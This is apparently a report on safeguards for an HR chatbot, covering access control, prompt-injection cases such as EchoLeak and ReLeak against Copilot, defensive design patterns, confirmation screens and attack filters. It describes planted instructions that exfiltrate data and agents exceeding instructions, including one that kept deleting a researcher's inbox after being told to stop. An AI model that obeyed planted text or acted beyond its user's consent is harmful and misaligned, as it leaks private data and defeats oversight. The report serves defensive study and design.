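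Natanzi and Tang (2026) point out in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that access control on retrieval does not protect secrets in the system prompt, which developers should assume users can extract. If a developer pastes the company's salary bands into the prompt, none of the five steps protects them.

### How well have researchers tested this?

Databases have had access control for decades, but there is little research on how well it works with language models. Bodea and colleagues reviewed 72 papers and found that most work on leaks from stored documents tries to remove personal details from the text. Far less deals with employees seeing data they shouldn't, which is the main worry for an HR department.

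Eight of the papers propose access control for stored data. The review gives it 0.65 out of 1 for relevance, a score that rises with the number of papers that discuss or implement a method. It gets only 0.17 for maturity, a score that depends on how many of the papers publish their code, test on more than one dataset and discuss the cost of running the method.

The low score means researchers have rarely tested access control in this setting, not that it failed when they did. Bodea and colleagues searched for papers in July 2025, so newer work is missing. They found very few tests on live systems and no tests of several protections used one after another. The company will have to test its own set-up, for example by logging in as an ordinary employee and asking for a colleague's salary.

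### When the user may see the data but the recipient may not

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that searches the emails, chats and files an employee is allowed to open. In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Aim Security found that an outsider could extract internal data from it by sending an employee an email, even if the employee clicked on nothing. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes this as the first known case in which prompt injection caused a concrete data leak in a product already in use.

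The flaw arose because Copilot put the outsider's email into the same model input as internal files, and its answer could make the employee's software contact an outside server. Microsoft had several filters against this, but the researchers got past all of them. The company fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the public announcement, and customers did not have to do anything. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer.

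The five steps above would not have prevented EchoLeak, because the employee was allowed to read the files, although the outsider was not. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes that the application check the permissions of everyone involved in an exchange. Suppose that Jonas emails his manager about his bonus and she asks the chatbot to draft a reply. The chatbot may use only what both of them are allowed to see. It needs her explicit consent to use anything else, and it must leave such material out if it sends replies without her review.

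Bhatt and colleagues, all at Microsoft, argue that only a fixed check of this kind can reliably prevent leaks. Output filters may catch a salary figure but miss the same information in another form. The rule would make a general office assistant much less useful, though, because much of its value lies in finding internal documents, and it could use almost none of them in a reply to a customer without someone's consent. An HR chatbot that answers only the person who is logged in would lose much less of its usefulness.

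Other researchers have since found similar flaws in Copilot. SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* reports that one of these flaws, SearchLeak, required the victim to click on a link and that Microsoft has fixed it. In December, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported on three related methods, together called ReLeak. Microsoft closed them on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, according to *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), and the researchers who discovered them knew of no real attacks. In one case, a documented block on outgoing traffic had not worked.

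Microsoft fixed each flaw, but new ones kept appearing for almost two years. This suggests that fixes alone won't be enough as long as an assistant combines private data, text from outsiders and a way to send data out.

### Least privilege for actions

Least privilege means that each part of a system gets only the rights it needs for its task. For the invented company's chatbot, this leads to three restrictions.

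One measure is to separate reading from writing. The part that searches policies can read documents but not change them. The function for leave requests can create a request for the logged-in employee, but it cannot approve one or edit the leave balance. An attack or a mistake might then produce an unwanted request, which the manager can reject, but it could not give anyone extra leave.

Second, the chatbot should have no internet access while personal data are in the model's input. The chat window should not load images or other content from outside addresses either. An HR chatbot needs little from the internet, because the policies and records it uses are all internal. To answer a question about public holidays in Bavaria, it needs a list that HR has loaded in advance. The connection to the model provider has to stay open, and the company needs a contract to protect the data that pass through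 it.

The third restriction applies once the model has read untrusted text, such as the training provider's brochure. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that such text must then be unable to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose assistant can reliably meet this condition with current kinds of language model, but they describe six designs that allow an assistant with a narrow task to meet it.

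| Pattern | How it works | Cost in usefulness | What an attack can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks functions from a fixed list and never receives their results | The chatbot handles only requests that the developers foresaw | Little, if every function on the list is safe |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads untrusted text | It cannot change the plan after seeing a result | Alter the content of a planned step, such as the wording of an email |
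| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns a restricted result, such as yes or no | The task has to split into independent pieces | Falsify the result for its own document |
| Dual LLM | One model uses tools but never reads untrusted text; a second reads it but has no tools | The first model cannot react to what the text says | Falsify the second model's output |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a short program, which then handles the untrusted text | The model cannot judge along the way whether the data answer the question | Alter the content that the program passes on |
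| Context-minimisation | The application removes the user's message once the model has turned it into a query | The answer ignores any detail that is missing from the query | Distort the query itself |

The action-selector pattern suits a request for a leave balance. The model picks the right function, and the application displays the number without sending it back to the model. The brochure needs the dual LLM pattern, in which a model without tools extracts the course date and price in a fixed format. The hidden line about the employee's salary then has no effect, because this model has neither her salary nor a way to send it. The brochure could still cause the model to report a wrong price.

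Beurer-Kellner and colleagues identify these benefits and drawbacks by reasoning through ten case studies, but do not measure them. One case is a booking assistant that can read calendars and contact restaurants and hotels. A user might ask it in one message to book a table and to check whether a colleague has any bookings this week.

A filter that admits only messages about bookings may let through a message that combines a legitimate request with one for a colleague's bookings. It is better to give the assistant exactly the same calendar access as the user. The assistant then cannot retrieve the colleague's bookings, and the user can still see everything she is entitled to.

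This still leaves the risk of hidden instructions in text by other people, such as a hotel description that tells the assistant to book the most expensive suite. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest two further limits. The assistant should see which times are free but not the event descriptions, which other people may have written. It should also settle its plan before the hotel descriptions are read, and leave reading them to a model without tools.

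The invented company could use the same idea for its team calendar. To find a free week for Jonas, the chatbot needs the dates when his teammates are away, but not the reasons. If the calendar function returns "absent, 3 to 7 August" without "sick leave", the model cannot disclose an illness.

### Training permissions into the model

All of these designs keep restricted data outside the model. Some companies want to fine-tune a model on internal documents instead, so that it handles their subject matter better, but such a model can leak its training data to anyone who uses it.

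Bhatt and colleagues therefore propose that a person may use a fine-tuned model only if she may read every document in its training data. At the invented company, all 5,000 employees could use a model trained on the staff handbook. If the company added pay reviews to the training data, only HR could use the model. Microsoft applies this rule in Copilot Tuning, a product for fine-tuning models on a customer's data.

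*Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid this all-or-nothing choice. It divides the training data into domains, each containing records with the same access rights. As in AdapterSwap, each domain gets its own small set of extra weights, called an adapter, and the surrounding system loads only the adapters for domains the user may access.

The team tested two models with about 7 and 8 billion weights on five public datasets. To check the separation, an auditor tried to tell from the model's output whether a text came from the active domain's training data or from another domain's. A score of 0.5 means the auditor did no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation. With one active domain, scores were between 0.93 and 1.00 on four datasets. They were lower on some tests with the fifth, whose domains were very similar. On one dataset, loading the wrong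 adapter cut accuracy by up to about 50 percentage points, so the restricted knowledge was in the adapters.

The results were worse for users with access to several domains. Running several adapters at once severely degraded the answers beyond two domains. When the team merged two adapters into one, separation scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.99. Training a new adapter for each combination of domains worked best, with scores from 0.72 to 1.00, but *n* domains can require up to 2ⁿ − 1 adapters, or 1,023 for ten domains. Jayaraman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach doesn't scale beyond a handful of domains and doesn't support deep hierarchies with overlapping rights.

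Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026) later combined two or three adapters in *PermDoRA* and scored only about 0.61 on the same kind of test. They conclude that their method does not provide strict isolation. However, their combined models answered at most about 1% of the questions correctly, so the adapters may have learned too little for a fair test. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that it is nearly impossible to separate restricted knowledge from a model's general abilities without making the model worse.

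Adapters could suit a company with a few large, stable divisions whose documents must be kept separate. They suit personnel records poorly because each of the 5,000 employees has a right to her own record, so each record would need its own domain and adapter. For systems with retrieval, Jayaraman and colleagues themselves say that access control belongs in the search engine.

### What access control leaves unsolved

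Access control enforces the existing permissions, even if they are wrong. Someone at the invented company may have saved a salary spreadsheet years ago in a folder that all staff can open, and it went unnoticed because nobody knew where to look. A chatbot that searches every folder an employee can open will find the spreadsheet as soon as someone asks about pay.

Bhatt and colleagues cite a news report from November 2024 that Copilot could let customers' staff read HR documents and chief executives' emails. Overly broad permissions are a likely explanation, since Copilot searches with the user's own access rights. The invented company can reduce this risk by connecting the chatbot only to folders that HR has checked.

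Labels can add a second layer of protection to ordinary permissions. Microsoft lets companies mark emails as confidential and keep Copilot from processing them, even for users who are allowed to open them. In January 2026 an error in the code made this layer fail, and Copilot Chat summarised confidential emails in users' own drafts and sent items. The damage was small because the ordinary permissions still worked. Microsoft told ITPro that nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see, and that it had corrected the error with a configuration update (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*). England's National Health Service posted a notice about the problem, but said that the emails had remained accessible only to their authors and that no patient data had been exposed (Shrivastava, 2026, *Microsoft Copilot Chat exposes confidential emails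 of users*).

Even when a label keeps a document's content hidden, the chatbot can reveal that the document exists. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test after the repair, using a confidential email about an invented project. Copilot Chat refused to disclose the content but confirmed that it had found an email on the subject. At the invented company, "I can't show you the document on closing the Dublin office" would be nearly as bad as showing it. This is a good reason to filter before the search, so that the model receives no sign that the document exists.

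Employees can also work out restricted facts from permitted ones. Suppose the company lets everyone see the average pay of any team with at least five members. Before Jonas joins, a team of six has an average of €50,000, or €300,000 in total. After he joins, the average for seven is €51,000, or €357,000. The difference, €57,000, is his salary. Checking each question alone would not catch this, because both answers comply with the rule. The company could make such calculations much harder by publishing averages only for large departments and updating them once a year.

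Finally, the chatbot can give a wrong answer even when the data are correct and the employee may see them. The database may return 19 days taken and 11 remaining, and the model may write that she has 19 days left. Citing the source helps her check the answer but does not guarantee that it is correct, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note about a chatbot for medicine leaflets. For a leave balance, the application can insert the number into a fixed sentence instead of having the model write it. This does not work for a question about carrying over leave, because the model has to interpret the policy and apply it to the employee's situation.

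## When should the chatbot ask a clarifying question or request confirmation?

Access control keeps employees away from data they have no right to see, but it does not help when the chatbot misunderstands a permitted request. On Monday 3 August, an employee at the invented company types, "Book me off next Friday." She could mean 7 August or 14 August. The chatbot can ask a clarifying question to find out which date she means. Once the date is clear, the application can request confirmation by showing her the finished request and filing it only if she approves.

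Clarifying questions and confirmations catch different errors. Even if the employee answers a clarifying question clearly, the model may put the wrong date in the tool call. Hidden text in an uploaded brochure may also trigger a request the employee never made. A confirmation can catch both errors, though only late in the process. When the chatbot answers a policy question, there is no action to confirm, so only a clarifying question can help.

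### When is a question worth the employee's time?

The chatbot should ask a clarifying question when the expected harm from a misunderstanding is greater than the burden of asking, or *p* × *H* > *b*. Here *p* is the probability that the chatbot's best reading is wrong, *H* is the harm from acting on a wrong reading, and *b* is the burden of asking.

Suppose the chatbot would pick the wrong Friday with probability 0.3. Correcting the mistake would take 40 minutes, because the employee would have to withdraw the request and file a new one, and her manager would have to redo the rota. Not asking would therefore waste an average of 0.3 × 40 = 12 minutes, while a question takes about 1 minute, so the chatbot should ask. With these figures, asking saves time on average whenever the probability of error is above 1/40, or 2.5%, so the chatbot should ask even if it is much more certain of the date.

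Now suppose she asks for the travel policy, which exists as a full document and as a one-page summary. The chatbot may again pick the wrong one with probability 0.3, but she can get the other in half a minute. She would lose 0.15 minutes on average, so a question would waste her time. The chatbot should show the summary and add a link to the full document.

The rule assumes that her reply removes all doubt. If a probability of error *q* remains, the benefit of asking is only (*p* − *q*) × *C*. "Could you clarify your request?" may leave a lot of doubt, while "7 August or 14 August?" with a button for each date leaves almost none. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of people supervising agents that operate websites, suggests that users like having such choices. Agents frustrated participants by choosing among several valid options on their own and then only asking them to confirm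 the order. One wanted to see the top three options and choose before confirming.

The figures of 0.3 and 40 minutes are invented. The company could estimate the first from its own records by counting how often employees withdraw a leave request and soon file another for a different date. Developers can then apply the rule once for each function, so that the model does not have to estimate probabilities in every conversation. For example, the function that files leave would require exact dates, while the one that shows a policy would have no required details.

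### Which facts can the application look up?

A question wastes time if the application already has the answer. For a leave request, the division might look like this:

| Missing fact | Where the application gets it |
|---|---|
| Country | The login |
| Contract type and working days | The personnel database |
| Days of leave remaining | The leave database |
| Public holidays | A list that HR has loaded |
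| Which Friday | The employee, unless the other facts leave only one possibility |
| Full day or half day | The employee, or a default of a full day that the confirmation displays |

The chatbot can resolve some ambiguities by looking up a related fact. If the leave database shows that she already has 7 August off, she almost certainly means 14 August, and *p* falls close to zero. The contract type matters too, because a part-time employee who never works on Fridays needs no leave for either date.

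However, the application should not use a search to guess what someone wants. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example from the company's incident log involving Claude Code, a tool in which a model writes software and runs commands on a computer. A user told it to "cancel my job", meaning a task running on shared machines. The model searched the running jobs, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. If an employee with three leave bookings types "Cancel my leave", the chatbot should list all three and let her choose.

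Clarifying questions should also not invite the oversharing that Liao and colleagues warned about. To record sick leave, the chatbot only needs to ask "Which days were you away?" Asking "What was wrong?" would prompt the employee to disclose a diagnosis the application does not need.

### Do models ask when they should?

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how models respond to incomplete requests. They split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces. For example, one arithmetic problem began with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?", and later messages supplied how fast Jay made snowballs, how many he needed and how fast they melted. Another language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. The 15 models tested received no hint that information was missing.

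The models scored 39% lower on average when they received an instruction in pieces rather than all at once. One of the six tasks, turning a request into the right function calls, closely resembles filing leave. On this task, GPT-4.1 fell from 94.7 to 62.9 out of 100, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 97.8 to 36.3. In a smaller experiment with two models, splitting an instruction into just two pieces was enough to hurt performance.

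The researchers ran every conversation ten times to find out whether the models had lost ability or reliability. They measured ability by the 90th percentile of the scores and unreliability by the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Ability fell by 16%, while unreliability more than doubled. The same model could handle a request well on one run and badly on the next. One cause was that models attempted a full answer too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on their own wrong answers later in the conversation.

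*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) disputes part of this diagnosis. It notes that the simulated users were passive and did not correct the models' wrong assumptions. It attributes the drop in performance to a mismatch between what users express and how models interpret it. Rewriting the users' input recovered much of the lost performance.

Laban and Hayashi's figures support a remedy that is compatible with both accounts. The invented company's application should collect the employee's answers in a form and then give the model one fresh, complete request, such as "annual leave, Friday 14 August, full day", so that the model doesn't have to piece the request together from a long chat. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1 when the pieces arrived one by one, 65.3 when every message repeated the earlier pieces, and 76.6 when a final message restated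 them all. It scored 90.9 when it received all the pieces in a single opening message, with no failed attempts before it.

The 39% drop in this experiment measures how models from 2025 or earlier behaved by default. Current models may well ask clarifying questions more often. A developer can also tell the model what details it needs, which the researchers deliberately did not do. A well-designed HR chatbot should therefore do better.

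### Does training help?

Ordinary training may make a model less likely to ask clarifying questions. Developers commonly have people compare a model's replies and then train it towards the ones they prefer. People who see only the next reply may prefer a complete answer based on a guess over a clarifying question.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, instead compared responses by the final answers they led to. Simulated users who meant different things by the same words each answered the model's clarifying question, and a model then gave each user a final answer. The researchers scored the question by how many users got the answer they wanted. They preferred a direct answer if it did equally well, which discouraged needless questions.

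The team trained three small models and tested them on general-knowledge queries. They measured performance with F1, a score that rises with both the share of a model's answers that are right and the share of wanted answers it finds. Llama 3 scored 24.8 when it always answered directly. When it always asked a clarifying question first, it scored 30.9 after training on ordinary preferences and 36.5 after training on the simulated future turns.

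Training was less successful at teaching a model when to ask. People had labelled each query as ambiguous or clear, and a version of Llama 2 that could choose between asking and answering matched their labels 53.7% of the time. Choosing at random, but asking equally often, matched 52.1%. A separate model trained only to make this decision reached 59.0%. A good explanation for part of the disagreement is that Zhang and colleagues rewarded useful questions, and asking about an ambiguous query is useless if the model cannot answer it anyway. Still, these results favour having developers decide in advance which details a leave request must contain, and leaving the model to word the question, which it does well.

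### What does a sound confirmation look like?

The application itself has to hold each tool call until the user has approved it. An instruction to the model is not an enforced limit, as *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) shows with the case of a safety researcher who instructed an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and it did not stop when she told it to.

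At the invented company, the confirmation of a leave request could work like this:

1. The model outputs a tool call with the start date, end date and type of leave. The application stores these values as a pending request and files nothing.
2. Ordinary code checks the values. It rejects dates in the past and counts only the days on which this employee works.
3. Code, not the model, writes the summary from the stored values: "Annual leave, Friday 14 August, 1 day." The employee's own words, "Book me off next Friday", appear above it.
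4. The summary covers one action and names its consequences: "Your balance will fall from 11 days to 10. Your manager will receive this request."
5. The employee can approve, change or cancel. Her click approves the stored values and nothing else, so any change produces a new summary.
6. The pending request expires after, say, ten minutes. If she does not respond, the application files nothing.
7. After she approves, the application checks her balance once more and files the request once, even if she clicks twice.

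Several of these details come from work on agents that handle email and files. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) recommends that an approval screen repeat the user's original instruction and show the exact values that the software will use. The screen should also state the combined consequence in one sentence and link each claim to a record that the user can open. If the values change after the review, the software should check again. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends letting the user approve, reject or modify the action, and telling them clearly that the agent will pause if they do not respond.

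An action can look harmless by itself but cause harm in combination with earlier ones. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the user has no reason to refuse unless the request also shows what the file contains.

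### Which approvals count?

An employee may type "yes", "fine" or "just do it" at many points in a conversation, and not every such reply is consent to a particular action. Ghate, Saxon and colleagues (2026), in *RoleFUZZER*, wrote criteria for this as part of a test of whether models keep to their assigned roles. One of their five roles is an agent that works in a company's customer-management software and must obtain consent before sensitive actions. Their criteria translate easily to leave requests:

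- A vague question does not obtain consent. "Shall I go ahead?" fails because the employee cannot tell what will happen.
- A bundled question fails too. "Shall I cancel your August leave and book September?" asks about two actions, and she may want only one of them.
- Approval of something else does not carry over. If she replies "That's fine" to a message about her balance, she has not approved a request.
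- An instruction given before any question is not a confirmation, and neither is a report that somebody else has already agreed. "Book me off next Friday, my manager is OK with it" still needs a question that names the date.
- After a specific question, a clear instruction to carry out that same action counts as a yes.
- Filling in an unsaved draft is preparation, so it needs no consent.

Asking a user to confirm a request she has just made is useful because the tool call can differ from the request. For example, she may mean 14 August when the model has entered 7 August. If she types the full date herself, confirmation adds less, but it still catches cases where the model copies the date wrongly.

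RoleFUZZER is based on fuzzing, in which software testers feed a program many generated inputs to find the ones that make it fail. Here the inputs are simulated users whose goals conflict with the model's rules. One language model plays the user and another scores each reply. The team ran 240 conversations of up to eight turns with each of three models in the customer-management role.

Qwen3-32B clearly breached the consent rule in 17.1% of conversations by completing a sensitive action without first asking a specific question and getting a yes. Gemma-4-31B did so in 7.1% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 0.4%. Including milder lapses, such as vague or bundled questions, the rates were 32.5%, 32.3% and 7.9% respectively. The consent scores closely matched an automatic check of which records the agent had changed.

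Since Ghate and colleagues searched for users who cause failures, these rates are probably higher than a company would see in ordinary use. Also, none of the three models was the strongest of its time. The difference between them shows how much a company's protection would depend on which model it chose if it left confirmation to the model. An application that files a request only after recording a confirming click gives the same protection with all three.

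### Do people read confirmations?

The application can guarantee that a confirmation appears, but not that anyone reads it. The largest source of data on this is Claude Code, which by default used to ask for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, then gave a figure of 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

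A high approval rate alone does not prove carelessness, since most of the commands were probably safe. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task, and partway through swapped the text of one permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Repetition cannot explain why so few caught the command early on. However, they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than usual.

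*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a user may approve a routine-looking command that runs a script without seeing what the script does. Extra explanation does not necessarily help. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners said they skipped agents' reasoning because it took too much time or there was too much of it. The summary itself should therefore include anything an employee must know before approving.

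Hossain and colleagues report that better screens help. In their study, 80 volunteers each used one of four screens to judge 12 actions proposed by an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
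| The description and the exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a log of all steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. Arranging them around the consequence may have helped further, but the study was too small to be sure. After adjustment, the estimated difference was 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Even with the best screen, people approved about one in four unsafe actions and took twice as long as with the simplest screen.

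A confirmation should not replace the clarifying question about "next Friday". If employees approve a wrong date as often as the volunteers approved unsafe actions, not asking would waste an expected 0.3 × 0.55 × 40 = 6.6 minutes with the simplest screen, and 0.3 × 0.242 × 40, or about 2.9 minutes, with the best. Both are more than the 1 minute that a question takes.

An employee probably reads leave confirmations more carefully than a programmer reads permission prompts. She may see one a month rather than dozens a day, and it concerns her own holiday in words she understands. In Anthropic's data, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. This is weak evidence that they read the plans more carefully, since people may reject a plan simply because they would prefer a different one.

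None of these studies tested leave requests. The company could run its own version of Anthropic's experiment by asking 50 employees to try the chatbot and changing the date in one summary. It should do this before lowering its risk rating for unwanted actions because of a confirmation button.

### Fewer prompts, and undo for the rest

The usual reply to approval fatigue is to ask less often. Claude Code's newer design sorts actions by the damage they could do. Reading and searching need no approval, and neither do changes to files within the user's project, which the user can review and reverse. Only actions with a serious downside go through a further check. The invented company could sort the chatbot's functions in a similar way, including some that it might add later:

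| Action | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Show a leave balance or a policy | No prompt | Changes nothing |
| Save a draft request | No prompt, with an undo button | Nobody else sees the draft |
| File a leave request | Confirmation, with a button to withdraw it | The manager and colleagues plan around it |
| Cancel approved leave | Confirmation | A colleague may take the free days |
| File a request for a colleague | Block | The employee has no right to do this |

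Undo works only if the employee notices the mistake in time. The application can help by emailing her the date and holding the request for a few minutes before sending it to her manager. Undo also cannot reverse a disclosure, such as showing someone's salary to a colleague.

Yan's experiment shows that asking less often is not enough by itself. In it, 113 participants without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved or rejected every action. A second group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private data. A third group relied on automatic review by a model.

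The standing rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to an average of 10.9, but they blocked 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than approving every action did. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead under standing rules, participants approved 133 when prompted. The groups differed in several ways, so the experiment cannot show that fewer prompts made people less careful, but it gives no evidence that people automatically read more closely when prompts are rarer.

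Yan's results support making firm decisions in advance, and an employer can make many of them. For example, the application can always block the chatbot from filing leave for a colleague, so no employee should have to decide whether to allow it. The chatbot then needs to ask only what the employee alone can answer, such as whether 14 August is the day she wants.

Software can also do some of the checking. Anthropic has replaced most of Claude Code's prompts with a classifier, a model that processes the user's messages and each proposed action and blocks dangerous actions. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with the 1,053 testers. Hossain and colleagues' monitor works from a record of the agent's steps and cut the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out from 43.3% to 5.0%.

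Automatic checks are weaker at judging consent. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond its instructions, Anthropic's classifier missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to have the project's history overwritten. A classifier at the invented company would have a similar problem with "next Friday", because her words fit both dates. It could still flag unusual requests, such as 30 days of leave at once, for extra confirmation or review by HR staff.

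### HR-Agent, an early design with both mitigations

*HR-Agent* (Xu, Desai and colleagues, 2024), a paper by researchers at Amazon and the University of Cambridge, describes a prototype that uses both clarifying questions and confirmation for HR tasks such as time off and medical claims. Each task has a form with fields to fill. One small model identifies which fields an employee's message answers, and another copies the relevant words into them. The system then asks about the next empty field.

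HR-Agent fetches what it can from existing databases and asks the employee only for the rest. If it cannot find a value in the employee's reply, it asks a clarifying question. After more than three repeats, it should end the conversation and point to a relevant help page. It converts relative dates such as "tomorrow" to calendar dates such as "November 1st". Finally, it shows the employee the completed form and contacts the HR software only after she confirms.

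The confirmation was badly needed because HR-Agent got every value right in only 20.5% of cases on a test set of HR conversations, although this was the best result among the four methods compared. It got 55.4% of individual values right. Its main advantage was speed, with replies in under two seconds 94% of the time, against 4% for a system built on Claude. The researchers also describe it as confidential because it sends no conversation data to an outside language model. However, they also say it uses Claude to reword questions and complete dates, so some of what an employee types would apparently leave the company.

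Extracting the details has become much easier since then. In Laban and Hayashi's experiment a year later, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the right function calls about 95% and 98% of the time when the request was complete. The tests differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that developers no longer need specially trained small models to fill in a leave form. HR-Agent's order of steps is still sound: look up, ask, convert the date, confirm, then act. Errors now arise mainly when a request is incomplete or ambiguous, or when someone approves a summary without reading it.

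The test set came from a related Amazon project, *HR-MultiWOZ*, in which Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) used Claude to generate 550 conversations in ten areas of HR, including time off, for about $88 in model and labelling costs. They did not use real conversations because those would expose employees' private information. The generated conversations are all in English, and they stop before any function call, so they cannot be used to test whether a chatbot would file the right request. The invented company would have to add German examples such as "nächsten Freitag", which is as ambiguous as "next Friday", and record the request that the chatbot should eventually file for each one.

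## How much does blocking known attack patterns achieve?

A confirmation can stop a request triggered by a planted instruction, but only after the model has followed the instruction. A filter acts earlier, either by blocking text that looks like an attack before the model receives it or by checking the model's output before anyone sees it.

*A Systematic Literature Review on LLM Defenses Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreaking* (Correia, Achjian and colleagues, 2026) classifies 88 studies of defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking, in which users try to get forbidden content out of a model. Its scheme extends one by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and divides defences mainly by whether they act during a model's training, use or testing. Two further groups cover measures that limit the harm from a bad output and measures against attacks hidden in documents.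 Filters on input and output are the subject of 22 studies. The researchers could not determine which defence is best because the studies differed too much in their models, attacks and settings.

### From phrase lists to marked text

The simplest filter is ordinary code that blocks any text containing a phrase from a fixed list. A variant called fuzzy search also catches near matches, such as misspellings. In one comparison that Correia and colleagues cite, attacks succeeded 44.6% of the time against fuzzy search and 11.2% of the time against a language model used as a filter. Fuzzy search took 71 milliseconds and the model took 248. A phrase list works only in the languages it covers, so the invented company would need one in German as well as English.

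A trained classifier is a small model that has learned from examples of attacks and harmless text. It gives each new text a score between 0 and 1, and the application blocks anything above a threshold that the developer sets. The classifier can catch attacks whose wording nobody has listed, if they resemble its examples. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but blocks more harmless text.

A developer can also use a second language model as a judge. The judge receives the employee's request along with, say, the text of a brochure, and decides whether the brochure contains anything meant to make the chatbot do something the employee didn't ask for. This takes more time and money per text, and a clever attack might mislead the judge too. To save money, some systems run a cheap check first. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes one such system, which Anthropic built to stop jailbreaks.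 Only about 5.5% of its traffic goes on to the stronger second check.

Marking untrusted text, as Roy and colleagues did in their hiring audit, helps the model distinguish that text from instructions but does not block anything. The application can put a special character between the words, or it can encode the whole document, which the model then has to decode. According to Correia and colleagues, encoding gave the strongest protection of three marking methods but could also reduce the model's accuracy the most.

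| Method | Where it usually sits | How to update it after an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrases | User messages, documents, output | Add the new phrase in every language that staff use |
| Trained classifier | User messages, documents, results of tool calls | Retrain it on the new attack, or install the supplier's next version |
| Second model as judge | Documents, results of tool calls, output | Reword its instructions or add an example |
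| Marking | Documents, results of tool calls | Change the marker, or mark a source that the developers had overlooked |

Where a filter is applied matters as much as how it works. A filter on the chat box would miss an attack in the training provider's brochure, because the message the employee types alongside the brochure ("When does this course start?") is harmless.

Updating a filter can also make it raise more false alarms. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports on a classifier that protects agents browsing the web. After the researchers retrained it on their own attacks, the success rate of those attacks against one agent fell from 91.5% to zero, but false alarms on harmless pages with similar-looking pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9%. The company should therefore test every updated filter on a stock of old harmless messages before putting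 it into service.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the company's employees send 100,000 messages a month, of which 20 are attacks. A filter catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, so it flags 18 attacks and about 1,000 harmless messages. Fewer than 2% of the flagged messages are attacks. At two minutes per message, checking them all takes about 34 hours a month.

Let *π* be the share of messages that are attacks, *t* the share of attacks that the filter catches, and *f* the share of harmless messages that it flags. The share of alarms that are real is *πt* / (*πt* + (1 − *π*)*f*). In this example, catching all 20 attacks would raise the share of real alarms only from 1.8% to 2.0%. Reducing *f* to 0.1% instead would raise it to 15%, and reducing *f* to 0.01% would raise it to 64%. When attacks are rare, a buyer should therefore ask about false alarms first.

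Shire and Kim (2026) did the same calculation in *PIDS-Bench* for filters they had trained and tested. The best filter scored above 0.98 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy. If one message in ten were an attack, 89% of its alarms would be real, compared with 7% if one in a thousand were.

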